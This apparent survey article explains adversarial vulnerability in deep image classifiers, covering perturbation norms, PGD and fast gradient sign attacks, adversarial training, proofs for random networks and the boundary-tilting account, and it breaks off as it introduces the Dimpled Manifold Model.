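# Explanations of Adversarial Vulnerability in Deep Image Classifiers

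## What an adversarial example is and what has to be explained

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, although a person's answer would stay the same. The best-studied examples are pictures. A deep image classifier (a neural network with many layers that sorts pictures into a fixed set of categories) can name the object in a photograph correctly, then name something absurd after a change to the pixel values too faint for anyone to notice. Ordinary mistakes on blurred or unusual pictures are different because the pictures themselves are hard to classify.

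Adversarial vulnerability in deep networks has been publicly known since 2013, and researchers have proposed many explanations for it. Some concern the shape of the function a network computes, while others concern the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, patterns in the training data, or activity inside the network. It is not obvious which of these explanations contradict each other.

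### From pixels to a decision

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. The classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. A final formula turns the logits into probabilities, but this doesn't change which class is highest.

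The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest of the other logits. If a picture of a cat gets 5.1 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and less for everything else, the margin is 1.3. The classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the classifier's answer switches from one class to another, and the margin is zero on the part that borders the correct class. An attacker wants a small change that moves the image across this boundary.

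The size of a change to an image is commonly measured by its ℓ∞ norm or its ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In an image with four values, changing each by 0.03 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.06, while changing only one by 0.06 gives 0.06 on both. The two norms can differ more in images with more pixels. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of only 0.031 but an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, which is larger than the ℓ2 norm of 1 produced by changing a single value from 0 to 1.

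The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed in a stated norm. The usual ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The denominator is 255 because ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight levels in either direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a sensible classifier should ignore any change smaller than one level, since the file format discards such detail. The eight-level budget is a convention, used as an approximate limit on changes that would not alter the label a person gives.

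Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way of searching the allowed region for an error. The attacker has the network's weights and chooses a loss, a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse. The search starts at the image itself or at a random point within the budget. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether to raise or lower each value. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker moves every value one small step in the direction that increases the loss, brings back any value that is more than ε from its original value or outside the range 0 to 1, and repeats. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses typical settings of 20 or 100 repetitions with steps of ε/10. At ε = 8/255, a pixel value of 0.500 can then move between 0.469 and 0.531 in steps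 of about 0.003. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of size ε.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, this figure is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower it. Most papers now report it under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, three of which use gradients while the fourth only queries the network's outputs.

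### The facts to be explained

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used optimisation to test an expectation shared by most people in computer vision, that a network that does well on new photographs should at least be stable under very small changes to a photograph it already classifies correctly. Given an image x and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change r, in the ℓ2 norm, that makes the network give that label to x + r while all pixel values stay in range. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss on the wrong label, and adjusted the weight to find roughly the smallest change that worked.

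The attack worked for every image they tried on every network they studied. These networks included AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, which they made label pictures of other things as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 randomly chosen images was 0.0065, which is less than two of the 256 pixel levels. Later networks are no more robust unless they are trained to be. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers tested under attack, lists a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports that two undefended face classifiers with about 95% test accuracy also drop to zero under AutoAttack, at nearly the same perturbation limit. So very small perturbations are enough to make nearly all standard networks fail.

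Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation has almost no effect. Szegedy and colleagues showed this and, more surprisingly, that attacks transfer, meaning that an attack made for one model can also succeed against another. They split the training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which have different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which has the same layer sizes as A, on the second. All three misclassify about 2% of clean test images. The table gives their error rates on test images with either a perturbation made for A or random noise added, where size means the root-mean-square change per pixel.

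| Change added to the test images | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A, size 0.06 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, enlarged to size 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that noise fails to fool classifiers because its average effect along any fixed direction is zero, so it mostly misses the directions a classifier is sensitive to. Transfer is harder to explain. At the smallest size that fools A, only 5.9% of the images fool C, though this is still more than double the rate for noise. Enlarging the same perturbations by about 60% raises the rate to 43%. The two networks must therefore have weaknesses in common even though they shared no training images, which is hard to explain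 if each network's errors are accidents of its own training.

The perturbations also look like noise to people, even when the model has no hidden layers. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s and printed the perturbation that most harms its performance. It is a speckled pattern that a viewer cannot readily connect with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

The last fact concerns the defence that works best. Adversarial training means training on attacked images that keep their correct labels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write it in the standard form:

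min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the perturbation, y for the correct label and L for the loss. The inner maximum is an attack, usually a few steps of PGD, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. Using an early version of this method on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 90%, so the benefit comes from training on perturbations in harmful directions rather than from adding noise to the data.

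Robust models are usually less accurate on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared robust models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. Where a figure for the same architecture existed, the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. But this loss may not be inevitable. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues saw the clean error fall slightly with adversarial training, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

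### How robust the best classifiers are

On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, the highest published robust accuracy as of late 2026 appears to be 74.97%, with 95.76% on clean images. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached it in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* by adversarial training on real photographs and images from a generative model. Their clean accuracy is above the 94.78% of RobustBench's undefended network, though the best undefended classifiers get 99.5%. They tested only with AutoAttack, and robust accuracy can be lower under an attack adapted to the defence. One RobustBench entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an adapted attack. The leaderboard's top entry in April 2026 had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, compared with 44.04% for the PGD-trained network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018.

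The highest robust accuracy on ImageNet at ℓ∞ 4/255 seems to be 71.0%, which Wang and colleagues reported in 2024. Their model had a billion parameters, was trained on more than a billion captioned web images, and had 83.9% clean accuracy. The models that other researchers use are less robust. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared four high-performing robust classifiers with people, and the best of them had 62.3% robust accuracy.

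Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 model. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they fitted curves to the effect of more data and larger networks and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the images no longer fit their original labels. Those images are not adversarial examples under the definition at the start. The human study was small, but if it is roughly right, the gap that needs explaining on CIFAR-10 runs from about 75% to about 90%, not to 100%.

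Robust accuracy also measures behaviour only near natural images, so a network can resist attack and still place the boundary between two categories where people would not. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures matched individual people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time.

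### Rare but dense pockets

Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that images indistinguishable from ordinary ones could confuse a network that generalises well. They suggested that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" of the input space. On this account, the pockets are so rare that a test set almost never includes an image from one, yet they are dense, "much like the rational numbers", so there is one near virtually every test image.

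Tanay and Griffin worked out the analogy in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), using a classifier that labels real numbers as positive or negative. The classifier is right on every irrational number and wrong on every rational one. Its accuracy on randomly drawn test numbers is perfect, because a randomly drawn real number is irrational with probability one. But there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every test number, and the classifier gets all of them wrong. A classifier can therefore have perfect test accuracy and still make errors arbitrarily close to every test point.

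As Tanay and Griffin pointed out, that removes the paradox without explaining anything about networks. It leaves open why a deep network would learn such a strange rule and what in training would create the pockets. The analogy also cannot be literally true. A standard network's logits vary continuously with the pixels, so if the right class has strictly the highest logit at some point, it also has the highest logit throughout a small ball around that point. If the errors were dense, every such ball would contain one.

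Szegedy and colleagues' own measurements count against the pocket explanation. Three of their MNIST models were linear classifiers, whose class regions have flat sides and no room for pockets. Reducing one of these to 0% accuracy took an average distortion of 0.062, compared with 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers, so the linear model was nearly as vulnerable. Transfer is also hard to explain this way, since there is no evident reason why pockets scattered through one network should line up with those of another. The suggestion still works as a description, though not as an explanation, of the fact that errors are rare under random sampling but lie close to almost every image.

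### Levels of analysis

The explanations that followed differ in their level of analysis, meaning what they examine. Work on linearity looks at how the logits change near one image. Boundary accounts measure where the decision boundary lies and how it is tilted. Geometric arguments start from the space and the distribution of images, and some of them hold for any classifier that makes a few errors. Sensitivity bounds concern either the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input (Szegedy and colleagues had already computed upper limits on it, layer by layer), or the distance around a single image within which the answer provably stays the same. Another family studies which patterns in the training data predict the labels. The last examines the network's intermediate activations and how it packs many features into few dimensions. Accounts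 at different levels can describe the same failure. If an image has a margin of 1.3, and the margin falls at a steady 2.6 per unit of ℓ2 distance in the steepest direction, then the boundary is 0.5 away, and "the function is steep" and "the boundary is close" describe the same fact. Other pairs of accounts conflict. If a perturbation works by adding a pattern that really does predict the wrong class in the data, it is not also exploiting a flaw peculiar to one trained network.

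## Linearity and the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear function of thousands of pixels can change a great deal when every pixel changes slightly. Researchers had earlier guessed that the cause was the networks' extreme non-linearity.

### Many small changes that add up

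A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each of the d pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. Its score is w·x + b, where x is the image, w the list of weights and b a constant, and the sign of the score decides the class. A perturbation η changes the score by w·η, the sum of w_i η_i over all pixels. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker can choose each η_i freely between −ε and ε. Pixel i raises the score most when η_i is ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one, and it then contributes ε|w_i|. Over the whole image this gives

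η = ε · sign(w), so that w·η = ε · Σ|w_i| = ε · m · d

where m is the average absolute weight. Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount.

The budget ε stays the same however many pixels the image has, while the largest possible change in the score grows in proportion to the input dimension d. Suppose a linear CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 weights, each 0.01 in size with mixed signs, and ε is 8/255. Changing one pixel value can move the score by only 0.0003, but changing all of them to match the signs of their weights moves it by 0.96. Random noise that pushes each value up or down by the full ε mostly cancels out. Its typical effect is 0.01 · ε · √3072, or about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the way aligned changes add up to "accidental steganography", because the model responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights even when other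 patterns in the image are far stronger.

### From linear models to deep networks

A deep network has no single weight vector, but close to a given image its loss J is approximately linear:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η · ∇J(x)

The gradient ∇J(x) now plays the part of w, and the same reasoning gives the most harmful perturbation:

η = ε · sign(∇J(x))

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs one pass of backpropagation and should raise the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. For a linear classifier trained with logistic loss, the method raises the loss as much as any perturbation within the budget can, because the gradient always points along w or against it.

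On a deep network, the success of the fast gradient sign method depends on how far from the image the linear approximation holds. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to hold quite far because engineers choose network components that are easy to train, and those tend to be nearly linear. A ReLU unit passes a positive input through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A maxout unit returns the largest of several linear functions. Even networks with S-shaped activation functions train best when most units stay in the nearly straight middle of the curve.

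The attack was tried on several kinds of model. In the table, confidence is the average probability each model gave to its wrong answers.

| Model | Images | ε | Error under attack | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (softmax) classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

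A budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the pixel range. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or background, so people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled pixels, so it is not comparable with 8/255.

The RBF network served as a contrast because its units respond only to inputs close to a stored template, so their output drops as an input moves away in any direction instead of changing linearly. The network still misclassified many adversarial images, but its confidence fell from 60.6% on clean images to almost zero on those errors. This is consistent with the idea that linear behaviour causes confident errors, although a shallow RBF network is also a much weaker classifier, which confounds the comparison. Attempts to build deeper models that responded locally enough to resist attack ended in high training error.

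Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether the errors were specific to individual networks, in which case averaging should cancel them. They averaged the outputs of twelve maxout networks trained from different random starting points. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of images designed to fool the whole ensemble and 87.9% of images designed to fool only one member.

### Training against a one-step attack

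The method's speed made adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the losses on each clean image and its attacked version equally, and recomputed the attack as the network changed. Their MNIST network then made far fewer errors under attack, but its average confidence in the remaining errors was still 81.4%. Perturbations made for the original network produced a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, while those made for the adversarially trained network produced a 40.9% error rate on the original. On clean images, a larger network with 1,600 units per layer had a test error of 1.14% with ordinary training and an average of 0.782% over five adversarial training runs.

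For a linear classifier with labels y of +1 or −1, the worst perturbation reduces y(w·x + b) by ε · Σ|w_i|, so this training requires the classifier to get every training image right by at least that margin. This resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of Σ|w_i| to the loss, but the adversarial penalty fades once an image has a comfortable margin, while weight decay continues regardless. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied weight decay to the first layer of a maxout network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network with more than 5% error on its training images.

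Madry and colleagues later found that networks trained against one-step attacks are still fooled by attacks with several steps, as Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) recount in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. Extra steps don't help against a truly linear model, because its gradient is the same everywhere. If a network resists one step but not twenty, its gradient must change direction within the perturbation budget, so linearity cannot explain its remaining errors.

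### The objection from image size

Tanay and Griffin found the central step of the linear argument unconvincing. The change w·η grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but so does the original score w·x, if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution. Whether the class flips depends on the ratio between the two, and that ratio stays constant.

They tested this on 3s and 7s from MNIST. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, added a little noise to both versions, and trained a linear support vector machine (a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the training examples) on each. Both classifiers had a 2.7% error rate. To make 99% of test digits change class, the attack needed an ℓ2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both norms amount to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, because the small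 images have 784 pixels and the large ones 40,000. The large images were no easier to attack despite having 51 times as many pixels, and the perturbations looked equally strong at both sizes.

Tanay and Griffin also built a 10,000-dimensional problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, their classifier had weights near zero on the left half and equal weights on the right, and it made no errors on new images. An attacker who starts from a black right half must raise all 5,000 of its pixels by 0.5 to reach the boundary. By then the right half is mid-grey, and a person would also place the image between the classes. Raising the pixels further produces a real member of the other class.

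Tanay and Griffin's last objection was that attacks on linear MNIST classifiers differ in kind from attacks on deep ImageNet networks. The MNIST perturbations are plainly visible, and the weights behind them look like the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had found their pattern hard to connect with either digit. They disagree partly because Goodfellow and colleagues described only the signs of the weights, which discard their sizes, while Tanay and Griffin looked at the weights themselves. Comparing MNIST classifiers with ImageNet networks also changes the dataset as well as the model. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues had needed nearly the same distortion to defeat a linear model and a network with two hidden layers, so the MNIST attacks are probably visible more because of the digits than because of linearity.

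### When the attack does outgrow the signal

Both arguments about image size are correct, but they apply to different weights. For a linear score w·x, leaving out the constant, the distance from an image to the decision boundary is

|w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|

where ‖·‖ is the ℓ2 norm and θ is the angle between the image and the weight vector. Everything depends on how this angle behaves as d grows.

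If the weights are unrelated to the image, the terms w_i x_i have random signs and mostly cancel, as the noise did earlier. Their sum grows only as √d, while the aligned change grows as d. The cosine is then about 1/√d, and the boundary lies at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image with a typical pixel value of 0.5, that distance is 0.5, which is a root-mean-square change of a little over two of the 256 pixel levels.

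If the weights match a pattern in the image, the terms agree in sign and their sum grows in proportion to d, as does the effect of the attack. This happens in both of Tanay and Griffin's examples. Interpolation turns each pixel of a digit into about 51 similar ones, which multiplies the signal and the attack equally. In the black-and-white problem, every useful pixel carries the same information and contributes to the score.

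The linear argument therefore also requires the score on ordinary images to be small compared with ε · Σ|w_i|, a condition that its first statement left out. High dimension allows this condition to hold but doesn't guarantee it. In *Adversarial Examples, Explained*, Tanay later called high dimension neither necessary nor sufficient, and gave a two-dimensional example in which a tilted boundary passes close to the data.

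### Proofs for random networks

A network's weights are unrelated to any image only before training, when they are random numbers. The √d argument then applies directly to the first layer. Since 2020, several groups have determined mathematically whether it still holds after the later, non-linear layers, for increasingly realistic networks. They study a network with a single output H(x) whose sign gives the class, and look for a change much shorter than x that flips the sign.

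Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial perturbation for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. Their proof has three steps, each holding with high probability over the random weights.

They first show that the output is small. The weights have a standard scale that keeps signals from growing as they pass through the network, and each layer can multiply the average squared signal by at most the square of its activation function's steepest slope. For an image with values no larger than 1, this gives |H(x)| ≤ a, where a depends on the number of layers but not on the number of pixels.

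Next they show that, with a fixed number of layers, the length of the gradient is at least some constant C. The gradient is a product of matrices from the layers, and no layer is likely to shrink a given direction by more than a fixed factor, once changes in layer width cancel out.

The hardest step is to show that the gradient is nearly constant close to x. Within a distance of 2a/C, it differs from its value at x by at most C/3. Daniely and Mehalel bound the difference by a product of three quantities: the largest single entry of the gradients passed back through the layers, the most that a convolution can stretch its input, and the change in the slopes of the activation functions. As the image grows, the last two stay bounded and the largest entry shrinks towards zero, because a gradient of limited length spreads over more entries. To control the stretching, they split each convolution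 by frequency, as in Fourier analysis, which breaks one large matrix into small independent blocks.

Suppose H(x) is positive and we take a step of length 2a/‖∇H(x)‖ against the gradient. The output falls at a rate of at least two-thirds of ‖∇H(x)‖ throughout the step, so it falls by at least 4a/3 in total. Since it started at a or less, it ends below zero. For example, if a is 1 and the gradient has length 0.5, the step has length 4 and the output falls by at least 1/3 per unit, for a total drop of at least 4/3.

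Neither a nor C depends on the number of pixels, while the length of an image grows as √d if most of its values are not close to zero. The step is therefore of order ‖x‖/√d, a shrinking fraction of the image's length as d increases. No attack can do much better in general, since even a random linear function requires a change of that order. The theorem guarantees success with a probability of at least 95%.

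The theorem's conditions are restrictive. The weights must be random, the number of layers fixed, and the activation function smooth, which rules out ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect similar ideas to cover it. Layers must not widen too quickly. Every layer, including the input, must have more channels (values per position) than a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions, but a colour photograph has only three. The constants are also very loose. For a single convolutional layer with slopes of at most 1, the proof's formulas bound the step at about 15,000 in the best case, while no two CIFAR-10 images are more than 55.4 apart. The theorem establishes how the length of the step scales with image size, but it guarantees nothing for a photograph of ordinary size.

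Experiments suggest that real distances are far shorter. Bubeck and colleagues tested random networks with one hidden layer on random inputs of length √d, where d is the input dimension. Once d and the layer width both exceeded 50, a single gradient step could flip the answer for every input they tried. The smallest step that worked stayed about the same size as either grew. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, but needed larger dimensions and widths before the answer could be flipped for every input.

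### How the theorems developed

The line of proofs began with Daniely and Schacham (2020), *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. Their proof requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before, and their attack follows the gradient continuously instead of taking one step. But the result holds for any distribution of inputs, so the weakness comes from the network, not the data. It applies even to tasks that another classifier could perform robustly, which they considered the interesting cases because people perform such tasks without being fooled.

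Later work removed the restrictions one at a time. Bubeck and colleagues allowed two-layer networks wider than their input and needed only one step. They described their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis. For ReLU networks, they found that one fixed direction works for every input. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers. They also proved that if the number of layers grows as a power of d, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function and has no adversarial examples.

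Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the limits on width and relied on a weaker form of linearity. Earlier proofs showed that the function is nearly linear in a whole neighbourhood of the input, while theirs shows only that it is nearly linear along the gradient, which is all a one-step attack uses. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, later used the geometry of rotations to prove that nearby adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks. That proof gave no way to find them, and the distance it guaranteed was longer than the best possible. The 2026 theorem provided both a method and the shorter distance, but only under its extra conditions.

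These theorems measure perturbations in the ℓ2 norm, whereas the fast gradient sign method uses the ℓ∞ norm. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) covers the ℓ∞ case and proves that, for many standard architectures before training, the sum of the absolute gradient entries grows as √d. To first order, the attack raises the loss by ε times this sum, so an untrained network is more vulnerable on larger images at the same ε.

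### What linearity predicts and what it leaves out

The linear account predicts that one-step attacks will work and that logits will change linearly as an image moves along the attack direction. Ordinary trained networks largely bear this out. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST image of a 4 steadily along the direction given by their method and plotted all ten logits. The curves consisted of straight segments, and the image stayed misclassified over a wide range of ε. Adversarial examples along that line therefore form one broad region, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they lie in scattered pockets. Montanari and Wu add that purely geometric arguments can explain why adversarial examples are everywhere but not why a single gradient is enough to find them, while linearity explains both.

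Adversarial examples should transfer between models that learn similar weights, because a perturbation only needs to point roughly along a model's gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues generated adversarial examples for a maxout network and tested other models on them. When both models erred, a linear classifier chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for an RBF network. They accepted that similar weights don't explain all the shared mistakes. This account also doesn't explain what in the data makes the weights similar, a question addressed by work on shared features.

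Linearity alone is not enough to predict which datasets will have adversarial examples. The digits and the half-black, half-white images both have linear classifiers, but only the digits have adversarial examples. Predicting this difference requires knowing how the classifier's weights relate to the images.

There is much less theory for trained networks, because training makes the weights depend on the data and the proofs for random weights no longer apply. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks keep the near-linearity they start with. In a small test, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of 2 to 8 layers to separate odd from even digits. They scaled the images to length 28, which makes ‖x‖/√d equal to 1, and for most of 1,000 images they found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units. Montanari and Wu cite a proof by Vardi and colleagues that two-layer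 ReLU networks remain vulnerable after training, but it assumes at most about √d training examples, which is about 55 images for CIFAR-10, compared with 50,000 in its training set.

The architecture also doesn't force a trained network to be linear. As Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, a network with a large enough hidden layer can represent a function that is flat around every training image and changes only in between, which a linear model cannot do. Ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn such a function. Tanay and Griffin looked for the rest of the explanation in the position of the learned decision boundary, which can separate the classes well and still lie very close to the images.

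## Decision boundaries that lie close to the images

Natural images take up very little of the space of possible pixel arrays. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) illustrates this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a dataset varies most. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance, and in MNIST, 153 of 784 do. Researchers therefore often picture natural images as lying on or near an image manifold, a usually curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

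A decision boundary has only one dimension fewer than the whole space, so it extends far beyond the manifold. Test accuracy depends only on where the boundary cuts through the manifold, not on how close it runs to the images elsewhere. On Tanay and Griffin's view, the boundary crosses the manifold at a shallow angle, as two almost parallel sheets of paper might cross. A short step off the manifold therefore takes an image across the boundary, even though the image is a long way from the other class along the manifold.

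### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin worked this out for linear classifiers, with the nearest-centroid classifier as their reference point. This classifier averages the training images of each class and gives a new image the label of the closer average. Its boundary lies halfway between the two averages, i and j, at right angles to the line that joins them. An attacker who starts at i, moves straight to the boundary and continues for the same distance beyond it arrives exactly at j. For most other boundaries, the same move ends at a different point, the mirror image m(i). Tanay and Griffin defined the adversarial strength as

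s = arctan( ‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖ )

The strength s is zero when the mirror image coincides with j. It approaches 90° when the mirror image is nearly identical to i, even though the classifier gives it the other label. If the boundary passes midway between the two averages, s equals the deviation angle, the angle between the classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier.

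A small example shows how the deviation angle can grow without harming accuracy. Suppose each image consists of two numbers. The first averages −1 in one class and 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in each. The second averages 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.001, and carries no information about the class. The nearest-centroid classifier uses only the first number. We can tilt its boundary by adding k times the second number to the score. The results below assume that both numbers follow normal distributions.

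| Weight k on the second number | Deviation angle | Error rate | Distance from a class average to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0.62% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 78.7° | 0.62% | 0.20 |
| 20 | 87.1° | 0.63% | 0.05 |
| 100 | 89.4° | 0.76% | 0.01 |

At k = 20, the second number typically changes the score of a natural image by only 0.02, so it almost never affects the answer. But an attacker can choose values that natural images don't have. The point on the boundary nearest the class average (1, 0) is (0.998, −0.050). Reaching it changes the informative number very little and the second number by 50 of its standard deviations.

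Tanay and Griffin derived a general formula for normally distributed data. Let r be the standard deviation along the tilting direction divided by the standard deviation along the direction that the classifier used before. Tilting the boundary from angle θ₁ to angle θ₂ then changes the predicted class of a fraction

(1/π) · [arctan(r · tan θ₂) − arctan(r · tan θ₁)]

of the images. With r = 1/1000, a tilt from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the predictions.

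In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) tilted the decision boundary of a linear classifier for 3s and 7s by adding more and more weight along a direction in which MNIST images do not vary. The classifier's error rate stayed at 2.0% while the perturbation needed to fool it kept shrinking. They also altered the first layer of a four-layer network trained on photographs of house numbers, using 32 directions of low variance. Accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the median ℓ2 norm of a successful perturbation fell from 1.5 to 0.067. Accuracy therefore puts almost no limit on how close the boundary can come to the images. Because the researchers added the tilt by hand, these experiments do not show whether ordinary training produces it.

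### Tilting as a result of overfitting

Tanay and Griffin suspected overfitting, in which a classifier fits accidental details of its training images. They tested this by varying regularisation, which restrains the weights to produce a simpler rule, even if that rule misclassifies some training images. They took their earlier problem with half-black and half-white images, on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples, and replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. No classifier can do better than chance on noise, so the lowest achievable error rate was 2.5%.

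A support vector machine with regularisation misclassified 2.2% of the training images and had a deviation angle of about 3°. Without regularisation, it fitted every training image, including the noise, and the angle rose to 87°. Faint, speckled perturbations much like those that fool deep ImageNet networks then changed its classifications. Both classifiers were linear and had the same number of inputs, so neither linearity nor image size can explain the difference.

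On the 3s and 7s of MNIST, the deviation angle was about 4° at the strongest of seven levels of regularisation and 83° at the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level. As regularisation weakened below that level, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the weights shifted towards directions of low variance.

Regularisation protected the classifier only when it acted on the pixels themselves. Tanay and Griffin also tried whitening the data first, a common step that rescales every principal component to the same variance. The support vector machine then had a test error of only 1.5%, but its weight vector was almost perpendicular to the nearest-centroid classifier's. Perturbations with a length of about 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it because whitening had hugely magnified directions in which the images barely varied.

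From these results they drew up a classification of adversarial examples:

- Type 0 examples affect the nearest-centroid classifier itself, because the mirror images of its inputs do not always belong to the other class.
- Type 1 examples affect classifiers whose deviation angle is no larger than that of the most accurate linear classifier. They are the price of better accuracy.
- Type 2 examples affect classifiers with a larger angle than that. A less tilted boundary would be at least as accurate, so these examples are avoidable.

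Tanay and Griffin conjectured that the adversarial examples of deep networks are type 2 and come from a non-linear form of tilting. Their main evidence was that the perturbations look alike. They did not know how to regularise a deep network well enough to test the idea, or whether this was possible.

### The Dimpled Manifold Model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed that training brings a deep network's decision boundary close to the images in two phases. The boundary starts in a random position. In a short clinging phase, training pulls it towards the whole image manifold. In a longer dimpling phase, training makes shallow dents in the boundary, so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other.

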